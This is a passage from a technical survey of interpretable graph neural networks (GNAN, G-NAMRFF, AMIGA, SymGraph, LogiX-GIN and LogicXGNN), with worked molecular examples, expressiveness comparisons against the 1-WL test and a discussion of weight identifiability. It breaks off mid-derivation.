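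Each $f_k$ takes a single variable, so a reader can plot it as a curve, which may rise, level off or fall again. For example, the first triangle in a molecule could add a lot to the score and the tenth almost nothing. The curves do not affect each other, so a reader can study them one at a time. Recent versions learn each curve with a small neural network.

### One curve per feature and one for distance

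Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, applied this idea to graphs. Their Graph Neural Additive Network, or GNAN, learns one curve $f_k$ for each node feature and a single distance curve $\rho$ that all the features share. Node $i$ gets one number per feature:

$$[h_i]_k = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right) f_k(x_{jk}).$$

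Here $x_{jk}$ is feature $k$ of node $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from node $i$. The input to $\rho$ is 1 for the node itself, ½ for a neighbour and 0 for a node that no path reaches. Dividing by $n_i$ splits the weight for each distance equally among the nodes at that distance, so if ten atoms lie three bonds away, each counts for a tenth of what a single atom there would. The model adds up a node's numbers to predict a property of that node, and the numbers of all nodes to predict a property of the graph.

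Ethanol without its hydrogens, C–C–O, has three nodes. Suppose the feature curves give 1 for a carbon and −2 for an oxygen, and the distance curve gives 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at distances 0, 1 and 2. The middle carbon has two neighbours, so each gets half of the 0.5.

| Receiving atom | From end carbon | From middle carbon | From oxygen | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
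| Middle carbon | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Oxygen | 0.2 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.3 |
| Total sent | 1.45 | 2 | −2.9 | 0.55 |

The molecule's score is 0.55. The bottom row gives a second way to calculate it,

$$s(G) = \sum_j w_j \sum_k f_k(x_{jk}), \qquad w_j = \sum_i \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\,\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right),$$

in which each atom's feature value is multiplied by a position weight $w_j$ that depends only on distances. An atom at either end of the chain has a position weight of 1.45 and the middle atom has 2, whatever their elements. With the oxygen in the middle, the molecule is dimethyl ether and its score is 1.45 + 1.45 − 4 = −1.1.

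### How few plots are enough

A GNAN for the Mutagenicity dataset has 14 features, one per atom type. Each feature is either 0 or 1, so its curve shrinks to a single number. The whole model then consists of 14 numbers, one distance curve and a constant of −5.6672, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show it in one figure. (The constant enters at every atom before the distance weighting, so its total effect depends on the size and shape of the molecule.)

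They also draw a heatmap in which each cell contains the product of the two curves for one element and one distance. This product leaves out the division by $n_i$. In the ethanol example, the cell for an oxygen at distance 1 would contain −1, but the middle carbon receives only −0.5 from its oxygen.

Other datasets need many more plots. PubMed is a network of 19,717 papers about diabetes, with 500 word features and three classes, so a GNAN for it has 1,500 feature curves and three distance curves. A reader can look up the curves for "insulin" but is unlikely to study all the others.

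Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel (2026), in *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation*, used GNAN's distance curve to study how far away a measurement can be and still help estimate voltages in a power grid. Grid operators measure only part of a grid and have to estimate the voltages everywhere else. The researchers trained GNAN on simulated grids with measurements at 90% of the connection points. The distance curve declined gradually in a grid of 144 points, but was close to zero beyond the immediate neighbours in a grid of 248. When they extended the model to use data about the power lines, the curve for the larger grid stayed roughly level up to 49 steps away. They conclude that distant points can carry useful information and that the original architecture had suppressed it.

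The accuracy figures make this conclusion doubtful. The extension reduced the error for voltage magnitudes in the larger grid by 13%, but increased the error for voltage angles more than tenfold. In the 144-point grid, GNAN's error for voltage magnitudes was over 100 times that of a graph attention network, a message-passing network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A distance curve from a model that fits this badly describes the model correctly but is weak evidence about the grid.

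### What GNAN gives up

Position weights do not depend on the elements, so GNAN cannot represent a joint effect of two atoms. Dichlorobenzene is a ring of six carbons with two chlorines and four hydrogens attached. It comes in three forms, with the chlorines three, four or five bonds apart. All six outer positions have the same position weight by symmetry, so the three forms get the same score whatever the curves look like. ShareGNN can distinguish them because chlorine–chlorine pairs at different distances have different weights.

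Features of a single node cannot interact either. In a social network, GNAN could learn one effect of a user's age and another of the user's income, but no special effect of being both young and rich. *FraudGNAM* (Lee and Kim, 2026) adds terms for pairs of features to an additive model that detects fraud. The software library PyTorch Geometric includes M-GNAN, an experimental extension of GNAN whose shape functions can take several variables (*torch_geometric.contrib*). Such terms take more work to inspect, since the 14 atom types form 91 pairs and the 500 words form 124,750.

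The structure of the graph enters only through distances, which are identical in $K_{3,3}$ and the triangular prism. If all nodes have the same features and these add up to $f$, both graphs get the score

$$6f\,\big(\rho(1) + \rho(\tfrac12) + \rho(\tfrac13)\big),$$

although only the prism contains triangles.

When all nodes have identical features, dividing by $n_i$ cancels the number of nodes at each distance. A node's value in a connected graph then depends only on how far away its farthest node is. GNAN therefore gives the same score to some graphs that distances can distinguish, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. In both molecules, the farthest carbon is three bonds away for two of the carbons, four bonds away for another four, and five bonds away for the last four. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tried leaving out the division, which would avoid this problem, but the model then needed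 longer training, and accuracy fell within the 1,000 passes through the data that they allowed.

### Which atom gets the credit

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues object that GNAN's node scores are blurred. In their example, the features of two neighbouring nodes, *u* and *v*, contribute 1 and 0, and the distance curve gives 1 for the node itself and 0.5 for a neighbour. They calculate a score of 1 for *u* and 0.5 for *v*, so *v* appears relevant although its own features contribute nothing.

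These scores are totals received, like the last column of the ethanol table. The totals sent, like the table's bottom row, are 1.5 for *u* and 0 for *v*. Both pairs add up to 1.5, but only the totals received have the blur.

The paper on GNAN has two versions, which define a node's contribution differently. Equation 3 of the NeurIPS 2024 version, *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach), defines it as the total the node receives, and the objection is correct for that formula. However, Equation 2 of the same version, which defines a node's influence through one feature, uses the total sent. In the November 2026 version, Equation 3 also uses the total sent, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The blur therefore comes from one way of reading the model, and a user can avoid it without retraining. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues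 presumably used totals received when they compared GNAN's explanations with those of other models, which may have put GNAN at a disadvantage.

The total a node sends still depends partly on the rest of the graph. The 1.5 for *u* includes 0.5 that exists only because *v* is there to receive it. The two carbons in ethanol have the same feature value but score 1.45 and 2 because one is in the middle of the molecule. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also object that GNAN multiplies feature and distance effects together and so does not show them individually. This objection applies to both formulas. For predictions about single nodes, the total received is the natural choice because it is the prediction itself.

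### Mixing before applying the curves

Reddy, Saketh and Chandran, in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*, proposed a smaller additive model in 2025. They object that GNAN needs the distance between every two nodes, which is costly in large graphs, and a separate multilayer network for each curve. Their model, G-NAMRFF, first mixes each feature across nearby nodes with a filter

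$$H = \sum_{r=0}^{R} \alpha_r \tilde L^r, \qquad \tilde L = I - \tilde A,$$

where $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and the $\alpha_r$ are learned. It then applies one curve per feature to the mixed values and adds up the results. Each curve is a weighted sum of cosine waves with random frequencies (the "random Fourier features" of the title), and training adjusts only the weights. With 100 features, 100 waves and $R = 5$, there are 10,006 numbers to learn. A GNAN with five-layer networks would have about 1.7 million. Reddy and colleagues put the reduction at 168 times.

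Because the mixing comes first, the curves are harder to interpret. For example, a filter with $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = -\tfrac12$ combines each atom's features with those of its neighbours. In ethanol, the oxygen feature becomes 0.5 at the oxygen, 0.35 at the middle carbon and 0 at the end carbon, so the curve for "oxygen" is a function of an atom's element and surroundings combined.

Reddy and colleagues suggest using the coefficients $\alpha_r$ to see how far away the important information lies. This works only roughly, because $\tilde L^2 = I - 2\tilde A + \tilde A^2$ also contains terms for zero steps and one step. If $\alpha_1$ is −2 and $\alpha_2$ is 1, the one-step terms cancel, even though $\alpha_1$ is larger in magnitude.

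Mixing first has the advantage that atoms of the same element can have a joint effect. If the chlorines in dichlorobenzene are on adjacent carbons, a filter with $R = 2$ gives each of those carbons the features of both chlorines. No atom receives both when the chlorines are opposite each other, so the scores can differ. But G-NAMRFF still gives $K_{3,3}$ and the prism the same score if all nodes have identical features, because $\tilde L$ turns identical features into zeros in any graph whose nodes all have the same number of neighbours. For the same reason, the model also cannot separate the ring of six nodes from the two triangles, whereas GNAN can.

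### Mining unusually frequent patterns

AMIGA, the Attribute-Motif Interaction Graph Additive model of October 2026, uses patterns in place of distances. A program finds them in the training graphs:

1. Take all 29 connected patterns with three to five nodes, ignoring node labels, and count their induced occurrences.
2. Make 500 randomised copies of the training graphs. To randomise a graph, repeatedly pick two edges, *a–b* and *c–d*, and replace them with *a–d* and *c–b*, unless this would join a node to itself or duplicate an edge.
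3. Keep each pattern that is significantly more frequent in the real graphs than in the copies, after a correction for testing 29 patterns at once.

The swaps preserve each node's degree (its number of neighbours), so a pattern cannot qualify because of degrees alone. For example, a single swap can turn two separate triangles into a ring of six nodes, so triangles would count as unusually frequent in a dataset full of such pairs.

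This procedure selected 4 patterns for Mutagenicity, 7 for NCI1 and 21 for a dataset of proteins. Counting all 29 candidates took 0.15 seconds for Mutagenicity and 2.5 seconds for a set of 91,581 small molecules. The limit of five nodes makes counting fast but excludes the six-membered ring, which sharply improved predictions in Bouritsas and colleagues' experiment. The selection also ignores the classes, so it might leave out a rare pattern that occurs only in mutagenic molecules and include a common one that occurs equally in both classes.

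### Three terms for each node

For each node $v$ and each selected pattern, AMIGA takes the logarithm of one plus the participation count and rescales the result. On this scale, going from no occurrences to one is as large a step as going from one to three. With $x_v$ for the node's features and $c_v$ for its rescaled counts, the model computes

$$z_v = F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v), \qquad s(G) = \beta_0 + \sum_v z_v.$$

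$F$ and $A$ are each a sum of curves, one per feature. $S$ and $B$ are each a sum of curves, one per pattern. $F$ is the effect of a node's features alone, and $S$ is the effect of its patterns alone. The product $AB$ is an interaction, so the same pattern can raise the score at one kind of atom and lower it at another.

Suppose triangles are the only pattern, and training produced these values for cyclopropanol. $F$ is 0.1 for carbon and −0.5 for oxygen, and $A$ is 1 for carbon and −2 for oxygen. $S$ is 0.4 for a node in one triangle and −0.2 for a node in none, and $B$ is 0.3 for a node in one triangle and −0.1 for a node in none.

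| | Features | Structure | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ring carbon | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Oxygen | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Whole molecule | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The three terms and the constant $\beta_0$ add up exactly to the score. The oxygen is in no triangle but still has a structure term, because AMIGA shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. Nothing passes between nodes, so the features of one atom can't affect another atom's score. The total for a single pattern is the sum of its curve over all nodes.

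The product keeps the model small. On Mutagenicity, where atom type is one variable and there are four patterns, the model consists of two lists of values for the atom types, eight curves and a constant. But the product also restricts the form of the interaction. Since $B$ is the same for all elements, bromine's interaction with every pattern must be the same multiple of carbon's. For example, if bromine's interaction with triangles is twice carbon's, its interaction with squares must also be twice carbon's.

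Training uses only the correct answer for the whole graph, so the terms for individual nodes could still be wrong. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on 2,000 random graphs of 12 nodes. The target was the sum of a feature effect, an effect of three-node chains and an interaction between a second feature and triangles, plus some noise. AMIGA recovered the nodes' feature, structure and interaction terms with typical errors of 0.088, 0.037 and 0.065, while the true effects could be as large as about 3. This was a favourable case, because the target had exactly the form that the model assumes, the researchers supplied the two patterns, and the features were independent of the structure, unlike in molecules, where an oxygen usually has fewer neighbours than a carbon.

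Two other artificial datasets show that each term can be necessary. In one, the target is the sum of the node features inside house-shaped motifs. Adding the interaction term to a model with only the feature term reduced the average error from 449.5 to 10.4, while adding the structure term did not help. In the other, the target is the number of houses, and the structure term reduced the error from 5.15 to 0.01.

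### Dividing a contribution among overlapping patterns

A chemist may want to know how much one particular ring contributes, but AMIGA's curves apply to nodes, and a node can be in several rings. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues therefore compare each node's structure term with what it would be if the node had a count of zero, and divide the difference equally among the occurrences that contain the node. If $h_v$ is the participation count of node $v$ and $s(h)$ is the pattern's curve as a function of that count, an occurrence $U$ gets

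$$\phi(U) = \sum_{v \in U} \frac{s(h_v) - s(0)}{h_v}.$$

The four carbons of bicyclobutane form two triangles that share a bond, so two carbons are in both triangles and two are in only one. Suppose the triangle curve is −0.1 for no triangles, 0.3 for one and 0.5 for two. A carbon in one triangle is 0.4 above the value for none and contributes all of this to its triangle. A carbon in both is 0.6 above and contributes 0.3 to each. Each triangle's total is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0. Adding −0.1 for each of the four carbons to the two triangles' combined 2.0 gives 1.6, the sum of the four atoms' structure terms. The interaction term divides in the same way.

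These shares add up correctly, but they do not measure the effect of removing a triangle. Breaking a bond that belongs to only one of the triangles leaves three carbons in one triangle and one in none. The four carbons' structure terms for triangles then add up to 0.8, so the total falls by 0.8, not 1.0. The figures differ because the curve flattens, so the second triangle adds less than the first. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn against treating the shares as causal effects.

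### What AMIGA cannot distinguish

AMIGA can separate the prism from $K_{3,3}$, but it doesn't account for which elements are near each other. Without hydrogens, every atom in ethanol and dimethyl ether is in exactly one chain of three atoms. Both molecules have two carbons and one oxygen, so AMIGA gives them the same score. Even with hydrogens included, the three forms of dichlorobenzene also get the same score, because all six outer positions have the same participation counts.

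| Pair of graphs | GNAN | G-NAMRFF | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_{3,3}$; triangular prism | Same score | Same score | Can differ |
| Decalin; bicyclopentyl | Same score | Same score | Can differ |
| Ethanol; dimethyl ether | Can differ | Can differ | Same score |
| Dichlorobenzene with chlorines adjacent; opposite | Same score | Can differ | Same score |

Counting patterns with labelled nodes would remove this weakness but make the list of patterns much longer. AMIGA also has no term for combinations of patterns. A node in both a triangle and a square gets the effect of each, adjusted for its own features, but the model cannot learn that only the two together make a molecule mutagenic.

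## Logical rules over pattern counts

In an additive model, a pattern's contribution doesn't depend on which other patterns the molecule contains. A logical rule such as "mutagenic if the molecule has at least two of pattern A and none of pattern B" makes the effect of one pattern depend on the other, so A has no effect when B is present. The rule also uses thresholds, so going from two occurrences of A to five changes nothing. The reader checks a condition instead of adding up contributions.

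### Logic programs and boosted subgraphs

Rules like this go back to the 1990s, when Ross King, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues applied inductive logic programming to mutagenic nitro compounds, including the molecules in MUTAG. Their program receives facts such as "atom 3 is a carbon" and "a double bond joins atoms 3 and 4", then searches for rules that cover many of the mutagenic molecules and few of the others. A rule can describe a ring exactly because it can contain a separate variable for each atom. However, the number of candidate rules grows very quickly with their length.

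In 2004, Taku Kudo, Eisaku Maeda and Yuji Matsumoto combined many tiny rules instead. Each rule predicts one class if a particular subgraph is present and the other class if it is absent. They used boosting, which adds one rule at a time, focuses on the graphs that earlier rules got wrong, and gives each rule a weight. The program doesn't have to try every subgraph. A large subgraph can occur only in graphs that contain its smaller parts, which limits how well any extension of a subgraph can do, and the program skips the extensions when that limit is too low. A later version, gBoost, readjusts all the weights whenever it adds a subgraph.

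Boosting produces a weighted sum of patterns that records whether each pattern is present, not how often it occurs. It uses the classes to choose the patterns, unlike AMIGA, which selects its motifs without them.

### SymGraph on two small molecules

SymGraph, which Geng and colleagues published in February 2026, contains no neural network. It learns decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no splits. Propylene oxide makes a useful comparison with cyclopropanol because it also has three carbons and one oxygen. Its oxygen takes the place of *c* in the ring, and the atom *d* attached to *a* is a carbon. SymGraph processes both molecules as follows:

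1. For each atom, cut out everything within a fixed number of bonds (here one), including all bonds among those atoms. Ignore the elements and compute an identifier for the shape, called a hash.
2. Within each shape, group the atoms that a symmetry of the shape can swap. Such a group is an orbit. Count the elements in each orbit.
3. For each shape, train a decision tree to predict the molecule's class from these element counts. Each leaf, or end point, of the tree defines a predicate, which combines a shape with a condition on its elements.
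4. For each predicate, count the atoms in the molecule that satisfy it.
5. Train a second decision tree to predict the class from these counts.

| Atom | Shape around it | Orbits in cyclopropanol | Orbits in propylene oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Triangle with one atom attached | *a*: C; *b* and *c*: C, C; *d*: O | *a*: C; *b* and *c*: C, O; *d*: C |
| *b* and *c* | Triangle | All three atoms: C, C, C | All three atoms: C, C, O |
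| *d* | Single bond | Both atoms: C, O | Both atoms: C, C |

Suppose the tree for triangles splits them by whether they contain an oxygen, and the trees for the other two shapes have only one leaf. Cyclopropanol then has two atoms that satisfy the "carbon triangle" predicate and none that satisfy "oxygen triangle". Propylene oxide has none and two. The second tree can separate the molecules with one split, "at least one oxygen triangle". (On real data, SymGraph did pick out three-membered rings with an atom other than carbon as a sign of mutagenicity.)

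These predicate counts differ from both pattern counts and participation counts. Each molecule has one triangle but a predicate count of 2, because the neighbourhood of *a* has a different shape. Attaching another atom to *b* would lower the count to 1, and attaching one to *c* as well would lower it to 0, although the ring would remain. A rule that requires "no carbon triangles" can therefore hold for a molecule with a ring of three carbons. AMIGA's participation count for triangles would stay at 1 for every ring atom.

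### How fine the predicates should be

The number of leaves in each local tree determines how finely SymGraph distinguishes elements within a shape. For real datasets, Geng and colleagues allow up to 16 leaves per shape. Ten shapes would already have 16¹⁰ possible combinations of leaf counts, about a trillion, so they search with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random combinations, then mixes the better ones and changes some values by one, repeating these two steps for five generations. A combination scores well if the second tree is accurate and the total number of leaves is small. The program trains the largest local tree for each shape once and stores the leaf that every atom reaches at each smaller size, so it can evaluate a combination without retraining those trees.

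Geng and colleagues removed each part of the design in turn to find out how much it matters. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first for a single final tree and then for a random forest, which combines many trees. BBBP is a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain from the blood.

| Change | PROTEINS | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
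| Group atoms by distance from the centre, not by orbit | 2.9 / 3.6 | 3.0 / 3.2 | 3.8 / 3.2 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| Record only whether each predicate occurs | 6.2 / 3.7 | 1.3 / 1.4 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 2.5 / 1.0 |
| Leave out the genetic search | 3.7 / 2.5 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 0.7 |

Orbits make a consistent difference of about three points. Without counts, the tree loses 6.2 points on PROTEINS, a result Geng and colleagues stress, but accuracy there varied by more than four points between runs. On the three sets of molecules, knowing only whether a predicate occurs is nearly as good as knowing how often, so conditions such as "at least two" add comparatively little accuracy.

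### Does SymGraph exceed the 1-WL test?

Geng and colleagues claim that SymGraph is strictly more powerful than the 1-WL test. It can certainly separate some graphs that the test cannot. Like KerGNN, it separates a ring of six nodes from two triangles because it compares whole neighbourhoods. With a radius of two bonds, which they use for molecules, SymGraph also separates decalin from bicyclopentyl. Each five-membered ring in bicyclopentyl lies entirely within two bonds of any of its atoms, but the six-membered rings in decalin do not, because the opposite atom is three bonds away.

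The general proof has several gaps. It assumes that neighbourhoods with different shapes always get different hashes, but a footnote in the paper specifies Weisfeiler-Leman hashing, which gives the same hash to graphs that the 1-WL test cannot tell apart. For example, a central node may have six neighbours that form either one ring or two separate triangles. Either way, each neighbour is adjacent to the centre and two other neighbours, so the centre's neighbourhood gets the same hash. SymGraph can still separate these two graphs because the outer nodes' own neighbourhoods differ. The program also finds orbits by comparing Weisfeiler-Leman hashes, so it may merge nodes that no symmetry can swap. This probably matters little for molecules, whose atoms have few neighbours.

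The other part of the proof concerns neighbourhoods of the same shape whose elements are in different orbits, as in cyclopropanol and propylene oxide. In both molecules, *a* has two carbon neighbours and one oxygen neighbour, so one round of message passing gives it the same vector in both. The second round gives it different vectors, because the oxygen's vector now reflects whether it has one neighbour or two, and *a* receives that difference. The proof's conclusion that the vectors stay the same after any number of rounds is based only on the first round and is wrong. More generally, SymGraph distinguishes orbits by Weisfeiler-Leman hashes, so enough rounds of the 1-WL test on the same neighbourhood would also detect that the elements are in different orbits.

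A separate proof shows that counts can distinguish one copy of a graph from several copies, while mean, maximum and minimum pooling cannot. The proof does not cover sum pooling, which can also make this distinction.

SymGraph can also fail where message passing succeeds. One example is a pair of molecules, each a chain of twelve carbons, with a chlorine on the fifth carbon in the first and on the sixth in the second. Only the first molecule has a carbon that is two bonds from the end of the chain and three from the chlorine. A message-passing network with three layers can use this difference to tell the molecules apart. SymGraph with a radius of two gives both the same counts, because no neighbourhood contains both the chlorine and enough of the chain to locate its end. Extracting neighbourhoods lets SymGraph distinguish some graphs that the 1-WL test cannot, but SymGraph is not strictly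 more powerful than the test.

### The logic of message passing

Message passing has a logic of its own. Graded modal logic describes a node $x$ with formulas of the form

$$\varphi(x) ::= P(x) \;\mid\; \neg\varphi(x) \;\mid\; \varphi(x)\wedge\psi(x) \;\mid\; \exists^{\ge N}y\,\big(E(x,y)\wedge\varphi(y)\big).$$

$P$ is a label such as "carbon", $E(x,y)$ means that an edge joins $x$ and $y$, and the last form means that at least $N$ neighbours of $x$ satisfy $\varphi$. In cyclopropanol, only *a* satisfies "carbon with at least one oxygen neighbour". Formulas can be nested, so "has a neighbour that is a carbon with an oxygen neighbour" is also a formula, and *b*, *c* and *d* satisfy it. The oxygen *d* counts because *a*'s oxygen neighbour is *d* itself, and the logic cannot require a different oxygen.

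Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that for every formula of this logic, some message-passing network computes whether each node satisfies it. Conversely, if such a network computes a node property that first-order logic can define, graded modal logic can define it too. Each level of nesting in a formula corresponds roughly to one layer of the network. The logic cannot detect triangles because it cannot check whether a path has returned to its starting node.

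Graph neural networks can compute some properties that first-order logic cannot define in general. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives the example of a node with more neighbours of one kind than of another. For atoms, which have few neighbours, a formula could define this property by listing the cases. Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, prove that networks with a global pooling step can express properties that C2, the two-variable logic with counting, cannot.

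The correspondence also shows when a rule needs the word "not". Wałęga and Cuenca Grau show in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) that a formula without negation is enough if adding nodes and edges never changes a network's answer from yes to no. This condition holds for a network that learned "contains a nitro group" but not for one that learned "no more than two oxygens".

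Naming nodes solves the problem with triangles. In *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, Soeteman and ten Cate study networks that mark individual nodes and work on the subgraphs around them. When the number of neighbours is bounded, these networks can distinguish the same nodes as graded hybrid logic, which can name a node and refer back to it. A triangle is then easy to define as three steps along different edges that start and end at the same named node.

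### LogiX-GIN builds the logic into the layers

Could a network compute such formulas openly, so that nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards? This is the aim of LogiX-GIN, which Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) present in *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*. Every node carries a list of values close to 0 or 1, each of which stands for a property that the node has or lacks. Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues, in *LogiX-Me*, set out the steps of a layer:

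1. Add up the neighbours' lists, which gives the number of neighbours with each property.
2. Replace each number with 1 if it falls in a learned range, such as 2 to 4, and with 0 otherwise.
3. Combine the results in a logic layer, whose weights cannot be negative.

Ragno (2025), in *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gives an example of the last step:

$$y = \sigma(5x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.5).$$

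Here $\sigma$ is a function that exceeds ½ exactly when its input is positive. The output therefore counts as true when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 2.5. The first input is enough alone, and the other two are enough only together, so the rule is $x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3)$. Because no weight is negative, activating another input can never make a true output false, so listing the smallest sufficient combinations gives the whole rule. To allow "not", the network also includes the opposite of each property as an input.

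The weights are then no longer the explanation. Changing the 5 to a 3 would not change the rule, but lowering it to 2 would change the rule to "at least two of the three". A reader who took 5 to mean that $x_1$ matters two and a half times as much as $x_2$ would misunderstand the model.

The function that checks the range in step 2 uses sine waves, so the ranges repeat. A condition that holds for 2 to 4 neighbours may also hold for 8 to 10. This hardly matters for atoms, but in a social network a rule that lists only the first range could be wrong.

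Deep stacks of logic layers are hard to train because the training signal fades as it passes back through them. Ragno therefore first trains an ordinary five-layer GIN whose values are nearly binary, then trains the logic network to copy the GIN layer by layer, and finally trains the logic network on the real task. The final rules describe the logic network's own computation rather than the GIN's, which makes them more faithful than rules that only approximate another model.

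On MUTAG, LogiX-GIN typically finds nested rules such as "has a carbon neighbour that has a nitrogen neighbour with at least two oxygen neighbours". This resembles a nitro group attached to a carbon but does not specify which bonds are single and which are double. Palumbo and colleagues' LogiX-Me adds conditions on bonds, which makes the rules chemically more precise, but its accuracy on Mutagenicity, NCI1 and BBBP was about the same or slightly lower.

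Graded modal logic also limits what these rules can express. Geng and colleagues warn that LogiX-GIN could mistake a tree for a house-shaped motif, which contains a triangle, if the numbers of neighbours match. LogiX-GIN still classifies every test graph correctly on BAMultiShapes, an artificial dataset with houses, wheels and grids. The numbers of neighbours are evidently enough to classify these graphs, and a person reading the rule adds the interpretation "house".

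### LogicXGNN extracts rules from a trained network

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, start from an ordinary trained network and look for rules that reproduce its predictions. The method is the forerunner of SymGraph and shares its hashes and orbits:

1. Fit a decision tree to the pooled vectors of the training graphs to find which of their numbers matter and at what thresholds.
2. Apply the same thresholds to each node's vector, which turns it into a short string of zeros and ones.
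3. Combine this string with the hash of the node's neighbourhood. Each combination is a predicate.
4. Record which predicates occur in each graph, and train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them.
5. Use further trees to translate the zeros and ones into conditions on the elements in each orbit.

The researchers measured how often the rules gave the same answer as the network, adjusting for unequal class sizes. Agreement was 85% on BBBP, 83% on BAMultiShapes, 81% on Mutagenicity and 74% on both NCI1 and a set of film networks. The two earlier rule extractors they tested did much worse, and one produced chemically impossible fragments, such as rings containing hydrogen. Even so, the rules for NCI1 disagree with the network on about a quarter of the molecules, so they cannot be the reason for its predictions on those molecules.

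Some disagreement arises because the method computes thresholds from averages over whole graphs, but the program applies them to single nodes. With a threshold of 0.18, a molecule whose four atoms have the values 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 is below the threshold on average (0.125), although one atom is above it. The method then records only whether such an atom is present, not how many there are.

The hashes pose a more basic problem. They are computed from cut-out neighbourhoods, so they can distinguish a triangle from part of a longer ring, although Geng and colleagues state that they give the predicates the same expressive power as standard networks. The extracted rule might therefore refer to triangles even if the network cannot detect them and relies on a feature that tends to occur with them in the data. The agreement score would not reveal this. SymGraph avoids the problem because its rules are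 themselves the model.

### Long rules, nested rules and forests

A rule can describe a model exactly and still be too long to use. Suppose a logic layer has 20 equally weighted inputs and becomes true when at least ten are active. That condition is short in words, but written out with "and" and "or" it needs 184,756 combinations. If each input is itself a rule from the layer below, the formula grows again at every level. Geng and colleagues found that extracting rules from a five-layer LogiX-GIN took more than ten hours on a fast graphics card. For their comparison on BBBP, they used two layers and selected and translated the output by hand. Their criticism of LogiX-GIN's rules on BBBP therefore applies to a smaller model than the one Ragno and colleagues recommend.

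Nesting can also make rules shorter, because a property can be defined once and reused. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* does this with decision trees that build on the results of earlier trees, one stage for each layer of the original network. SymGraph has only two levels, which keeps its formulas shallow, but to understand a condition such as "fewer than two of predicate 824", a reader has to look up both the shape and the element conditions that define the predicate.

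SymGraph's own demonstration on BAMultiShapes shows how hard this can be. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three kinds of motif. Geng and colleagues print the rules from a tree of depth five, with three clauses for class 1, and a key that assigns three predicates to houses, three to wheels and two to grids. One clause requires a grid predicate and a wheel predicate, which matches the definition of class 1. Another requires one house predicate but excludes a wheel predicate and a grid predicate. If each predicate is simply replaced by its motif, this clause becomes "a house, no wheel and no grid", which describes class 0.

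This is probably because each predicate covers only one exact neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods of a wheel's nodes vary with where the rest of the graph connects to it, so a graph can lack one wheel predicate and still contain a wheel. Geng and colleagues report that a tree of depth ten recovers the full rule, but such a tree can have up to 1,024 leaves. LogicXGNN has similar difficulties on this dataset. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), which presents a competing method, describes LogicXGNN's rules as long and not always matching the true logic.

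Replacing the final tree with a random forest gives up the single rule. A random forest combines the answers of many trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. In the genetic search, Geng and colleagues limit each tree to 48 leaves on most real datasets. A hundred trees of that size would have up to 4,800 paths, and each molecule would follow a hundred of them. The researchers call the forest a "gray-box" and suggest ranking predicates by importance, which measures how much the trees rely on each one. This ranking does not show whether a predicate favours or opposes a class, at what count it takes effect, or which other predicates it depends on. The forest is more accurate than the single tree on all the real datasets except one, where they virtually tie, so most of SymGraph's best results come from a model without a readable rule.

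## When different weights give the same predictions

If we read a weight of 3 on triangles as a fact about a model, we assume that any other weight would have given different predictions. A weight is identifiable if the predictions determine it uniquely. Many weights in pattern-based models are not identifiable. Changing some of them doesn't affect the score of any possible graph, and changing others affects only the scores of graphs outside the dataset. Two people could therefore train models that give the same predictions for every molecule in their dataset and still draw opposite conclusions from the weights.

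### Counts that determine each other

$K_{3,3}$ and the triangular prism are the only graphs with six nodes in which every node has exactly three neighbours. Each node is the middle of three chains of three nodes, which makes 18 non-induced chains in either graph. Each triangle contains three of these chains, so the number of induced chains is 18 minus three times the number of triangles. $K_{3,3}$ has no triangles and 18 induced chains, while the prism has two triangles and 12 induced chains.

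| Triangle weight | Chain weight | Constant | Score of $K_{3,3}$ | Score of the prism | Score of cyclopropanol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 | −18 | 0 | 6 | −10 |

According to the first row, triangles raise the score and chains are irrelevant. In the second, chains lower the score and triangles are irrelevant, and in the third both raise it. Substituting the relation between the counts into the score shows why the two graphs cannot settle the matter. With $T$ triangles, a triangle weight $w_T$ and a chain weight $w_C$,

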